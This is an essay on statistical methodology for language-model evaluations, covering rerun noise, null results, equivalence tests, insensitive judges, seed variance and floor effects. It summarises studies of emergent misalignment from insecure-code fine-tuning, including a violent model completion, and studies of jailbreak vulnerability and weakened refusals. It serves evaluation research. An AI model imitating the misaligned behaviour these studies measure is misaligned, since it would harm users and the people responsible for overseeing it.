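Kaplan cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported standard error of 2 points should be between 3.3 and 5. To account for related questions, Kaplan resampled each question together with all its paraphrases, so that ten versions of one question did not count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

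### Testing an unchanged model

Researchers can also measure noise directly by evaluating the same model twice with no training in between, because any difference between the two runs must be noise.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, twice on the same 200 maths problems without training it in between. They set the temperature to zero, which many people assume makes a model's answers repeatable. On the second run, the model failed 9 problems it had solved before and solved 6 it had failed. If someone had trained the model between the runs, these changes would have looked like evidence that training destroyed more abilities than it created.

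Most of the changes arose because the server processes many requests together, which can slightly alter the results. In a further test, sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. When Xu and colleagues instead randomly sampled 128 answers to each problem and required a clear shift in the success rate, only one of the 200 problems appeared to change.

This control also shows whether sampling more answers per question is worthwhile. Suppose the original sycophancy model gives different answers to 12% of the questions when asked twice, and the fine-tuned copy is equally inconsistent. Then σ₁² + σ₂² is 0.12, which leaves 0.08 of the total 0.20 for ω². Sampling ten answers per question would cut the total to 0.092 and the minimum detectable effect from 5.6 points to 3.8.

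Comparing an unchanged model with itself once may not be enough to measure benchmark noise. Xu and colleagues examined a rule that counts a problem as newly solvable if the model solved it in none of 128 attempts before training and in at least two afterwards. In one comparison of the unchanged model with itself, the rule gave no false positives on 25 problems. When they compared eleven runs of the unchanged model with each other, the false-positive rate was 5.8%. Estimates based on four of those runs ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%.

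One experiment tested whether a model that trains on its own most common answers becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests. The test used 50 requests, with four answers to each. Three runs on the same saved models measured changes in the refusal rate of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 percentage points. Only the −11.5 change was statistically significant, so a team that ran the test once might have published a safety finding or reported no change, depending on the run.

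Xu and colleagues concluded only that any change was smaller than about 11 points, their minimum detectable effect. This is much better than reporting no effect, but it is still a little too strong, because an experiment misses a change equal to its minimum detectable effect one time in five, and the 95% interval for the middle run extended to a fall of almost 20 points. They needed more requests, since more answers to the same 50 would not have helped much.

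### What a high p-value leaves open

Suppose the sycophancy score falls by 1 point, from 30% to 29%, with a standard error of 2 points. The p-value is 0.62, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true change were zero. A high p-value means the data are compatible with no change, but they may be just as compatible with a large one.

The same 1-point fall means something quite different if the standard error is 6 points:

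| | Standard error of 2 points | Standard error of 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 95% interval for the drop | −3 to 5 points | −11 to 13 points |
| Power to detect a true 10-point drop | Over 99% | 38% |
| "Power" to detect the observed 1-point drop | 8% | 5% |
| Bayes factor for no change against a 10-point drop | About 22,000 | About 3 |

The noisier experiment has the higher p-value, although it provides much weaker evidence that the score stayed the same. Reporting only "not significant" hides this difference. In Arcuschin and colleagues' tables, "n.s." can also mean that nobody tested that bias on that model.

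Reporting the confidence interval is the easiest fix, because it shows whether a null result rules out the predicted drop. In the table, only the narrower interval excludes a 10-point drop, the size predicted here. That interval still includes a 4-point drop, so the result would not count against a metric that was expected to fall by only 4 points.

### Equivalence tests

To claim that the score effectively stayed the same, researchers can use an equivalence test. They choose the smallest change that would matter, preferably before they see the data, and test whether the results rule out changes that large in either direction. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that the standard version amounts to checking whether a confidence interval lies entirely within the chosen margin. This should be a 90% interval, because the procedure consists of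 two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. In the example, the interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3 points, so the result passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 4.

The equivalence margin needs a justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to test whether the eight models in one group were equivalent, because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points.

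When nobody has set a margin, researchers can report the narrowest margin the data support, which is 4.3 points in the example. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this because it has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make even a trivial effect statistically significant. Similarly, a 1-point drop on a very large sycophancy benchmark might be significant, but the prediction of a 10-point drop would still have failed.

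*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also takes its margins from the data, and describes them as bounds on the effect, not proof of equivalence. It reports one replication as inconclusive because the bound was so wide.

Equivalence tests need a lot of data. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* gives this formula for the number of questions, where d is the share on which the models disagree and m is the margin:

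n = ((z(α) + z(β)) × √d ÷ m)²

With 20% disagreement and a margin of 5 points, this formula gives 495 questions for 80% power, but the true power would be about 60%. If the real change is zero, random error in either direction can make the test fail, so the formula should use z(β/2), which is 1.28, instead of z(β), which is 0.84. This raises the required number to about 685 questions. The 500-question benchmark is easily large enough to detect a 10-point drop, but it is rather small for showing that the score moved by less than 5 points.

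### Bayes factors and observed power

A *Bayes factor* compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. For a true change of zero against a true drop of 10 points, with an observed drop of 1 point and a standard error of 2, it is

e^(((10 − 1)² − (0 − 1)²) ÷ (2 × 2²)) = e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000

The exact Bayes factor means little, because it depends heavily on the standard error. It would be about 85 with a standard error of 3 points, and about 3 with a standard error of 6. It also depends on how precise the rival hypothesis is, since a vague prediction is harder to refute. If the metric's defenders predict only a drop between 0 and 20 points, with every value equally likely, the Bayes factor in favour of no change is about 5, even with a standard error of 2.

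None of these figures gives the odds that the metric is invalid, since a failed fine-tune would also leave the score where it was.

Researchers sometimes respond to a null result by calculating their experiment's power to detect the effect they observed. This "observed power" adds no information because it is the p-value in another form. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to observed power of about 50%, and a higher p-value corresponds to less, so nearly every null result will seem underpowered by this measure, however good the experiment was. The experiment in the example had over 99% power to detect the drop that the researchers had predicted, but its observed power is 8%.

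Calculating power after an experiment is fine if the effect size comes from a source other than the results, such as the original prediction. Researchers can still estimate the noise from the data.

### Sorting null results

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) used minimum detectable effects to sort several null results from one experiment. Groups of three AI agents traded in prediction markets on yes-or-no questions, and each agent had some of the information needed to work out the answer. Galanis measured the error of the final price on a scale where a perfect price scores 0 and an uninformative price of 50% scores 0.69.

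Across 1,772 markets, Galanis found no significant improvement from letting the agents post public comments, giving them more rounds to trade, or telling them to think ahead. Economic theory had predicted these null results, but an experiment with too little statistical power would also have produced them. Galanis therefore needed to show that this experiment could have detected an improvement if the theory were wrong.

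The formula for independent questions would have been too optimistic here, because there were only 12 teams of agents and a few markets had enormous errors. Galanis used simulation instead. Each run added an artificial effect of known size to the data, randomly redrew the noise and repeated the statistical test, with 1,000 runs for each size. The minimum detectable effect was the size that the test detected in 80% of runs. For median errors, Galanis set the minimum detectable effect at 2.8 standard errors.

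| Null result | Minimum detectable effect | For comparison | Galanis's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comments, average error | About 0.8 | 7% of the standard deviation | Informative |
| More rounds, average error | About 2.0 | 17% of the standard deviation | Informative |
| Thinking ahead, typical error in the hardest markets | 0.36 | Typical error of 0.69 | Informative |
| Thinking ahead, typical error in the second-hardest markets | 0.38 | Typical error of 0.28 | Uninformative |
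| Starting price, average error | Larger than any effect simulated | None available | Not detectable |

In the second-hardest markets, the experiment could have failed to detect the effect of an instruction that reduced the typical error to zero. In the two easiest kinds of market, the typical error was already zero, so no instruction could have reduced it.

The conclusion about extra rounds seems generous. The standard deviation is large because a few markets had very large errors, and the average error was only 5.2. An effect of 2.0 would be almost two-fifths of that average, so the null result rules out a large benefit from longer trading but not a moderate one.

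An average can hide an effect that occurs in only some cases. The starting price had no detectable effect on average error, but Galanis found that it mattered in the hardest markets. Similarly, a sycophancy benchmark could show no overall change even if the score changed on one type of question.

### Judges that miss the change

A grader can also produce a null by failing to notice what changed. Suppose the researchers replace their yes-or-no questions with 500 essays for the model to comment on, and a language model acts as the judge of which comments are sycophantic. The judge correctly flags a share s of the sycophantic comments and wrongly flags a share f of the others. If the training does not affect these shares,

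measured change = (s − f) × true change

A judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would turn a 10-point drop into an 8-point one, which the researchers would still detect.

Some judges are probably much worse than that. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven language models as judges of whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They made small edits to the claims, some of which should have changed the verdict, such as deleting the word "may" or extending a finding from one region to all regions. Other edits changed only the format, style or word order. Three people independently checked which edits made a claim stronger.

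The judges kept the same verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have. This second rate ranged from 9.3% for the worst judge to 56.1% for the best. It was especially low for edits that removed a hedge, at 21%.

If a sycophancy judge were equally insensitive and 50 of the model's 500 comments stopped being sycophantic, the judge would register about 16 of those changes, and the score would fall by about 3 points instead of 10. Detecting the smaller drop would take roughly ten times as many essays, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. With a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval for the drop would run from about −1 to 7, which excludes the predicted 10. The result would appear to refute the researchers' prediction even though the model had changed as they expected.

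This comparison may be too pessimistic. Overclaiming in science differs from sycophancy, and Chen and colleagues deliberately kept their edits small. But fine-tuning may change a model's comments enough for most judges to notice.

The usual checks on judges would not reveal the problem. Many of them test for consistency, and a judge that gives every answer the same verdict is perfectly consistent. Checking agreement with human ratings is not much more reliable. Chen and colleagues found that a simple program using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, could predict 67.4% of the human votes, against 50% for guessing, in MT-Bench, a popular set of comparisons between chatbot answers.

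A better check is to give the judge pairs of comments that people agree differ in sycophancy, and count how often its verdicts differ too. If it distinguishes only a third of the pairs, the researchers should either predict a 3-point drop or find another judge. A metric includes its scoring rule, so a null caused by a poor judge counts against the benchmark as it stands. The questions may still be fine, which the researchers can check by having people regrade the saved answers.

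## Variation between fine-tuning seeds

The calculations above compare two particular models. If the fine-tuned copy scores 10 points below the original on a large enough set of questions, the researchers can be confident that this copy gives fewer sycophantic answers. They usually want to make a broader claim, such as that training on examples of polite disagreement lowers the score by 10 points. That claim covers every copy the same training could produce, but they have tested only one.

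A copy trained with a different seed would probably score differently. Most of the studies below use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In LoRA, the seed sets the starting values of those weights as well as the order of the training examples. Testing the first copy on 50,000 questions instead of 500 would measure its score very precisely, but researchers would still have to train the second copy to find out how much its score differs.

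### Seeds per arm

An *arm* is a group of models that researchers train in the same way. In the running example, one arm gets the anti-sycophancy examples and the other gets the same amount of neutral training. With k seeds in each arm, the variance of the difference between the two average scores is

2 × σ²(seed) ÷ k + question term

Here σ(seed) is the standard deviation of the scores of models trained identically except for the seed. The 2 is there because both arms vary. The question term is the squared standard error for two fixed models, including the randomness of their answers. It was 2² = 4 in the running example. Adding questions shrinks this term but not the first.

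Suppose σ(seed) is 3 points. With one seed per arm, the variance is 2 × 9 + 4 = 22, so the standard error is √22, or about 4.7 points. The power formula for fixed models then gives these results:

| Seeds per arm | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Power for a 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 points | 13.1 points | 57% |
| 1, with unlimited questions | 4.2 points | 11.9 points | 65% |
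| 2 | 3.6 points | 10.1 points | 79% |
| 3 | 3.2 points | 8.9 points | 89% |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 7.7 points | 95% |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 6.7 points | 99% |

The earlier calculation of how far a null result should lower belief in a metric used the 57% and 95% figures. Adding a second seed raises statistical power more than adding any number of questions.

Seed variance also changes what a flat score rules out. The observed fall was 1 point, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two fixed models excluded the predicted 10-point drop. The 95% interval for the effect of the training method, with one seed per arm, runs from a rise of 8.2 points to a fall of 10.2, so it does not exclude the predicted drop.

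Ignoring seed variation also produces false positives. Even if the anti-sycophancy examples had no effect, a test using the 2-point standard error would come out significant about 40% of the time, instead of 5%.

The table makes two simplifications. It uses the normal approximation, which treats the seed variance as known. With five runs per arm, researchers have to estimate the variance, so a t-test requires a difference of 2.31 standard errors for significance instead of 1.96, which cuts the power from 95% to about 89%. The table also keeps the question term at 4, although extra seeds average out some of the randomness in the answers. If models change 12% of their answers when asked twice, as assumed earlier, five seeds would reduce the term to about 2.1. The two corrections roughly cancel for five seeds.

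With one seed per arm, the researchers cannot estimate the seed variance. They have only one score from each arm, so they cannot tell how much of the difference came from the seed. The 3-point figure in the example would have to come from other runs.

### Seeds, questions and their interaction

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separates the sources of variation more finely, with a model from generalizability theory, which Cronbach later helped to develop for test scores. Applied to the sycophancy benchmark, the score of the model with seed s on question i at attempt r is

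y(s, i, r) = μ + a(s) + b(i) + ab(s, i) + e(s, i, r)

- μ is the overall average.
- a(s) is how much more or less sycophantic the model with seed s is than the others.
- b(i) is how easily question i draws a sycophantic answer from all of the models.
- ab(s, i) is the interaction, meaning that one seed's model does unusually well or badly on a particular question.
- e(s, i, r) is the remaining noise, such as the same model answering differently on another attempt.

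If an arm has S seeds, I questions and R attempts at each question, the variance of its average score is

σ²(a) ÷ S + σ²(b) ÷ I + σ²(ab) ÷ (S × I) + σ²(e) ÷ (S × I × R)

Only the number of seeds divides the first term. The second term cancels when both arms answer the same questions and the claim is only about those questions. To generalise to new questions, the researchers have to add a term for the possibility that training affects some questions more than others.

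Reveron-Fonseca applied this model, with 64 maps in place of the questions, to 60 small agents that learn by trial and error to pick up a ball in a grid world. The 30 agents with a memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than the 30 without. Within each group, the standard deviation between seeds was 8 to 9 points, so detecting a true gap of 10 points would take 11 seeds per arm. Testing every agent three times would reduce that only to 9. Estimating the gap to within 5 points would take 21 seeds on the same maps, but 178 if the estimate also had to hold for new maps, in which case adding maps would be much better than adding seeds.

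Using the same 30 seeds in both arms cancelled almost none of the variation. The gap between the arms varied from seed to seed about as much as it would have with unrelated seeds.

Yes-or-no verdicts were much noisier than scores. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, meaning that its success rate passed a threshold on two tests in a row. Retesting saved copies of the 30 agents that had a memory changed the verdict for 8 of them. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that acquired the task would take 93 seeds per arm.

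### How large the variation is

These agents are tiny, so seed variance has to be measured again for language models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two ordinary instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination. They gave every model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the same recipe gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

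A range of 9 points among five models suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. Some of that variation is noise from sampling the answers at a temperature of 0.7, and most of the study's other spreads were narrower. The 3 points in the running example are therefore plausible for a model of this kind, though perhaps a little high.

Whether one seed is enough depends on the size of the effect. Fine-tuning made every model in the study substantially more harmful than its original, and any single seed would have shown this. Raising the temperature had a smaller effect. It made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that Fraser and colleagues thought someone who had fine-tuned only one model might have reached a different conclusion.

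Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a larger spread in a larger model. They fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, and compared training datasets for several weeks before testing the effect of the seed. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question benchmark. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

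They describe the training variance as roughly twice as large as the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is plus or minus 3.4 points. This loosely compares spreads in points rather than variances. If the 3.4 is a 95% margin, as such figures usually are, the standard error is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation between seeds was 4.4 points, about 2.5 times as large, so the variance is more than six times as large.

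The estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points is very uncertain, because three runs are compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Assuming this estimate is correct, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would have needed about 11 seeds per arm to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, both of which were more than their budget allowed.

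The low-scoring run also failed to answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. This looks more like an occasional collapse than ordinary scatter, and a normal approximation describes such collapses poorly. If one run in three collapses like this, using a single run per arm can easily hide a real effect or create a false one.

Other measurements differed little between the same three models. All three reasoned in Greek and at similar length. A metric's variance across seeds is therefore a poor guide to the variance of other metrics.

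Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found the same for cognitive biases. They scored 32 biases from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias. When they fine-tuned the open model OLMo-7B three times on one dataset, its accuracy on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, stayed at 45% or 46%. Its scores for status-quo bias, a preference for whatever option is already in place, were −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27. Its scores for negativity bias were −0.03, −0.68 and +0.10.

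Most biases varied less than these two, and the standard deviation across the three seeds averaged about 0.10. Each of these scores came from 1,000 test cases, so the reversals are probably not due to having too few questions. A researcher who trained only the third model would have concluded that this fine-tuning produces a status-quo bias, while one who trained only the first would have concluded the opposite.

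### Seeds before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning experiments usually start from one pretrained model, which has its own pretraining seed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much that seed matters. They used 1-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 data recipes, with three seeds per recipe. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training with different seeds, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get round a model's safety training) 20 times.

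The models' average vulnerability, meaning how often they failed to refuse, varied for three reasons:

| Source | Share of the variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals are wide, but the two random sources together account for about as much of the variance as the choice of data. Estimating a recipe's average from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The recipes differed by about the same amount (a standard deviation of 3.5 points), so comparing two recipes using one model each put them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Using three pretraining runs per recipe cut the standard error to 1.99 points.

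If the 3.44 points divide in the same proportions as in the table, the post-training seed alone accounts for a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the pretraining run for about 2.7. Repeating a fine-tune on one pretrained model averages out only the variation from the post-training seed. Claiming that a training method works on a kind of model therefore requires several pretrained models as well as several fine-tuning seeds.

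The pretraining run had an even larger effect on which prompts worked. The vulnerabilities of two models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984 across prompts. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed, and to 0.779 when the data recipe differed too. Two models with the same average score can therefore have different weaknesses, and an intervention aimed at one model's weaknesses may have less effect on the other.

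Reusing a seed does not guarantee the same model. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed on their own hardware. After safety training, models from the three runs agreed with each other only slightly more than models from different seeds did (0.844 compared with 0.814). Small differences in how graphics processors order their calculations can accumulate over a long run. Reveron-Fonseca's agents trained on a laptop processor, where the same seed reproduced the same weights exactly.

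### Two seeds for each of twelve models

Fine-tuning with two seeds gives more evidence than using one, but it can still leave most of the variation between seeds unmeasured. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. A 2025 study had found this in GPT-4o after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced that result and then tested twelve open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters.

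They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code, trained a control on secure code, and then repeated both with a second seed.

The test consisted of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and a language model scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). One model completed the sentence about betrayal with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

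Each effect below is the control's average score minus the insecure-code model's, so a positive number means insecure code made the model worse. An asterisk marks a positive effect with a p-value below 0.05.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed | Misalignment found on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* | Both seeds |
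| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* | One seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* | One seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* | One seed |
| Six other models | 4B to 120B | −1.46 to 0.33 | −0.48 to 0.35 | Neither seed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 0.07 | No data | Not on the only seed |

The paper's text lists six models that never showed misalignment, but its summary table lists seven. In the full results, six models showed none on either seed. The seventh, Llama-3.1-8B, showed none on its first seed but has no result for the second, so the correct count for both seeds is six.

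Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that insecure code consistently misaligns only 2 of the 12 models (17%). That probably understates how common the effect is. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the significance threshold on its first seed (p = 0.051). All three "one seed" models had positive effects on both seeds, and standard errors calculated from the published p-values suggest that none differed significantly between seeds. If every seed had the same true effect and each test had 57% power, both of a model's tests would be significant only about a third of the time, and exactly one would be significant about half the time.

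The clearest sign that the seed mattered comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of the group of six. Insecure code made it slightly worse on the first seed (0.33, p = 0.057) and slightly better on the second (−0.37, p = 0.038). By the same rough calculation, answer noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap between these results, although the gap may look large partly because this model was singled out from eleven.

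The six nulls also differ in how informative they are. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard error for each pair of models was about 0.2 points, so the test could reliably detect an effect of 0.6 points. For GPT-OSS-20B, the standard error was about 1 point, and the minimum detectable effect was about 3 points. In GPT-OSS-20B, the test would have missed an effect as large as the one in Qwen3-235B about four times in five. These figures leave out seed variance, so the true minimum detectable effects are larger.

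Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned twelve models on reckless medical advice, which lowered the alignment scores of all twelve. The benchmark can therefore detect a change even in small models, which makes it more likely that insecure code really had little effect on most of them. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmark's questions about safety and harm are closer to bad medical advice than to insecure code.

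Across the open models and GPT-4o, larger models tended to show larger effects (r = 0.67), and only models with more than 200 billion parameters showed the effect on both seeds. The correlation depends heavily on a few of the largest models. Still, a large model is a better choice for testing a misalignment metric with insecure code, since a null result from a small one could easily mean that the training had not produced the misalignment.

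### The task came first

The result can also depend on when the model is tested. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during the 40 steps of training, and tested how insecure each copy's code was and how aligned its answers were. Seven combinations of model and seed ended up misaligned. On average, the last saved copy whose alignment did not differ significantly from the control's had already acquired 93% of the model's final tendency to write insecure code.

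DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this point after 8 steps on both seeds, having learned 93% of the task on one and all of it on the other. Qwen3-235B reached it after 24 steps on one seed, having learned 97% of the task, but after 12 steps on the other, having learned 75%.

These percentages are probably somewhat too high. Schreiber and Goldstein count a copy as safe if its p-value is at least 0.05, so a small amount of misalignment could have appeared earlier. For DeepSeek-V3.1 on the first seed, though, the measured difference stays near zero until step 8 and then grows sharply, so low statistical power probably doesn't explain the whole delay.

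A team that stopped training at step 8 could therefore confirm that the model had learned to write insecure code, find no change on a misalignment benchmark, and wrongly blame the benchmark, when the training had not yet changed the model's alignment.

Models sometimes changed even when their alignment scores stayed flat. Fine-tuning on insecure code reduced truthfulness, measured on a separate benchmark, in 13 combinations of model and seed, and reduced alignment in 7. Only 5 combinations showed both drops.

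### When only one run is affordable

Five seeds per arm means ten fine-tunes, which takes little compute for a small model but may be impossible for a very large one. Researchers with one run per arm can still calculate how much seed variance would undermine their conclusion. In the running example, with an observed fall of 1 point, the 95% interval excludes the predicted 10-point drop only if σ(seed) is below about 2.9 points. They can then use earlier runs, or repeated fine-tunes of a smaller model, to judge whether such a small value is plausible. Fraser and colleagues' results would make it doubtful, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos's results would make it even more doubtful.

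If there is money for one more run, it could be spent on repeating the control with a new seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos recommend checking seed variance before comparing training methods, since a large gap between two runs that differ only in seed is enough to show that small differences between methods are uninformative. A small gap is much weaker evidence that seed variance is low, because with two runs the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from less than half the estimate to about 32 times it.

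Scores from the saved copies of a single run can indicate how much results vary between seeds, using less compute than repeated runs. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) pretrained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the initial weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models usually also varied more among the last few saved copies of one run (R² of 0.82 for the initial weights and 0.86 for the data order). Averaging the scores of the last few copies also modestly improved predictions from small models about which training data would work best for larger ones. On a combined score for 30 tasks, the share of comparisons predicted correctly rose from 68.9% to 71.3%.

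This method can help researchers choose a steadier metric, but the correlation does not show that the two kinds of variation are the same size. Heineman and colleagues studied pretraining, where scores change slowly near the end. In a short fine-tune, misalignment may still be changing, as it was in Schreiber and Goldstein's models, so an average over saved copies could mix models with different amounts of it. Copies from one healthy run would also be unlikely to reveal that another seed would collapse.

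Researchers who train only one model per recipe can sometimes pool the results across recipes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared 15 separately trained models, some with a second training phase and some without. They found a difference of 6.9 points and concluded that it was real (p = 0.0008), although they would not have trusted a difference of that size between two single runs.

Researchers can also narrow the claim to the particular models they trained. Testing a metric requires only that the construct changed in the model being tested, even if the training method doesn't work on average, and researchers can measure that change directly. If an unlucky seed made a model only slightly less sycophantic, they should expect its score to fall only slightly. Accounting for the measured change removes the seed variance that comes from real differences in sycophancy, but the seed may also affect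 the score in other ways, such as by changing how often the model answers in the requested form.

Finally, they can use a stronger intervention that should produce a larger change. With one seed per arm, the minimum detectable effect in the running example is about 13 points, so the experiment would have about 99% power to detect a 20-point drop. The original score is only 30%, however, so it can't fall by much more than that.

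## Floor and ceiling effects

A *floor effect* occurs when a score starts so close to the bottom of its scale that training can lower it only slightly or not at all. A *ceiling effect* is the same problem at the top. Premise 4 of the argument for blaming the metric is that the score had room to move in the predicted direction, which holds only if neither effect occurred.

If a model gives sycophantic answers only 2% of the time on a benchmark, that benchmark is nearly useless for showing that training reduces sycophancy, but it has plenty of room to show an increase.

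### Ten answers out of 500

Suppose a well-behaved model gives sycophantic answers to 2% of the 500 questions, which is ten answers, and further training halves that rate. Five answers change. Even if all five improve and none gets worse, the exact version of McNemar's test, which treats each changed answer as a coin toss, gives

p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

The training had exactly the effect the researchers wanted, but the result is still not significant. Significance would have required six of the ten possible improvements, with nothing getting worse.

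This is partly a problem of low statistical power, so more questions would help. To detect the halving with 80% power, the researchers would need about 800 questions if no answer got worse, and about 2,300 if the two models' failures were unrelated.

At the very bottom of the scale, collecting more data doesn't help. If the model has practically no chance of giving a sycophantic answer to any question of this kind, it will score 0% both before and after training, however many questions the researchers ask or models they train. This is true even if training has made the model less sycophantic in ways that other questions would reveal.

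A null result caused by a floor or ceiling effect can look unusually convincing. If both scores are 0 out of 500, the difference is zero with no variation, so a simple confidence interval has no width and the result passes an equivalence test with any margin. The interval describes how precisely the researchers know the change in score, which doesn't help if the score could not have changed.

### Making room

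The easiest remedy is often to reverse the intervention. If researchers can't lower a sycophancy score of 2%, they can train a copy of the model to flatter people and predict that the score will rise. This tests whether the metric registers increases, which is only part of what a safety team needs to know.

The usual remedy for a benchmark that has become too easy is to write harder questions. A harder sycophancy question puts more pressure on the model to agree, for example by having the user get upset when contradicted. Good questions take work to write. They also change the metric to some extent, so evidence for the old version may not apply to the new one.

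Selecting only the questions that the model already fails can create a false improvement. If every question has a 2% chance of drawing a sycophantic answer, a model that failed ten questions did so by chance and would probably get all ten right on a second attempt without any training. When Chang and colleagues studied the prompts that broke a model most often, they avoided this problem by using half of the model's answers to select the prompts and the other half to calculate its failure rate.

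Graded scores can detect changes that a yes-or-no verdict misses. A judge might rate each answer from 0 to 10, or researchers might use the probability of the sycophantic answer where they can measure it. But a change in a graded score can be too small to matter to the model's users.

Repeated sampling helps if the model has a small chance of failing each question. With 20 answers to each of the 500 questions, a fall in every question's failure rate from 2% to 1% would be almost six standard errors, though this would take 20 times as much compute as running the benchmark once. Repeated sampling would not help if the model always failed the same ten questions and never failed the others, because fixing five of them would still change only five questions.

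Log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), change the scale without adding data. They are useful because equal changes in percentage points are not equally difficult at every starting point:

| Change in score | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 30% to 20% | −0.54 |
| 2% to 1% | −0.70 |

Measured in log-odds, the 1-point fall is larger. If training shifts the log-odds by a constant amount, an intervention that takes one model from 30% to 20% would take another from 2% to about 1.2%, a difference of four answers out of 500. A researcher shouldn't predict a 10-point fall for both models, because the second can fall by at most 2 points. Log-odds are also much less certain for scores near the limit (the standard error is 0.32 at 2%, compared with 0.10 at 30%), and a score of exactly zero has no finite log-odds.

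Log-odds do not always remove a ceiling's influence on comparisons, and a ceiling can exaggerate an effect as well as hide one. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used log-odds to study how well models solve maths problems in different languages. Accuracy was above 90% for a quarter of the model-language pairs. As the analysis progressively removed the saturated results, one estimated interaction with model size shrank from −0.265 to −0.188, so roughly a quarter to a third of the apparent effect came from the ceiling.

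Lack of room for improvement is also an easy excuse for a disappointing result, so researchers should check whether it applies. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) defines headroom as 1 minus the starting accuracy and tests whether it explains why rewriting prompts helped more on some tasks than on others. The correlation between headroom and improvement was only 0.047, so the ceiling was mostly not what limited the gains on those tasks.

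### Saturation below 100%

Labeling errors can put a scale's ceiling below 100% or its floor above 0%. If 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect model will score 95%. If 5% of the questions in a sycophancy test label a reasonable answer as sycophantic, a model that never flatters anyone may score 5%.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) studied this problem across 60 text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark *saturated* when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable in practice, and *stagnated* when they are indistinguishable but well short of that ceiling. A benchmark may stagnate because the models share a weakness, or because the benchmark is too noisy or has faulty questions. For example, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had tests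 that rejected working solutions.

Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

- standard error of a score s = √(s(1 − s) ÷ √n), where n is the number of questions
- R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ standard error of the difference
- saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models have similar scores and close to 0 when their scores are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. Because the index uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, in practice it measures whether the top models are indistinguishable, not whether they are near the ceiling. It can be high even when every model scores around 60%.

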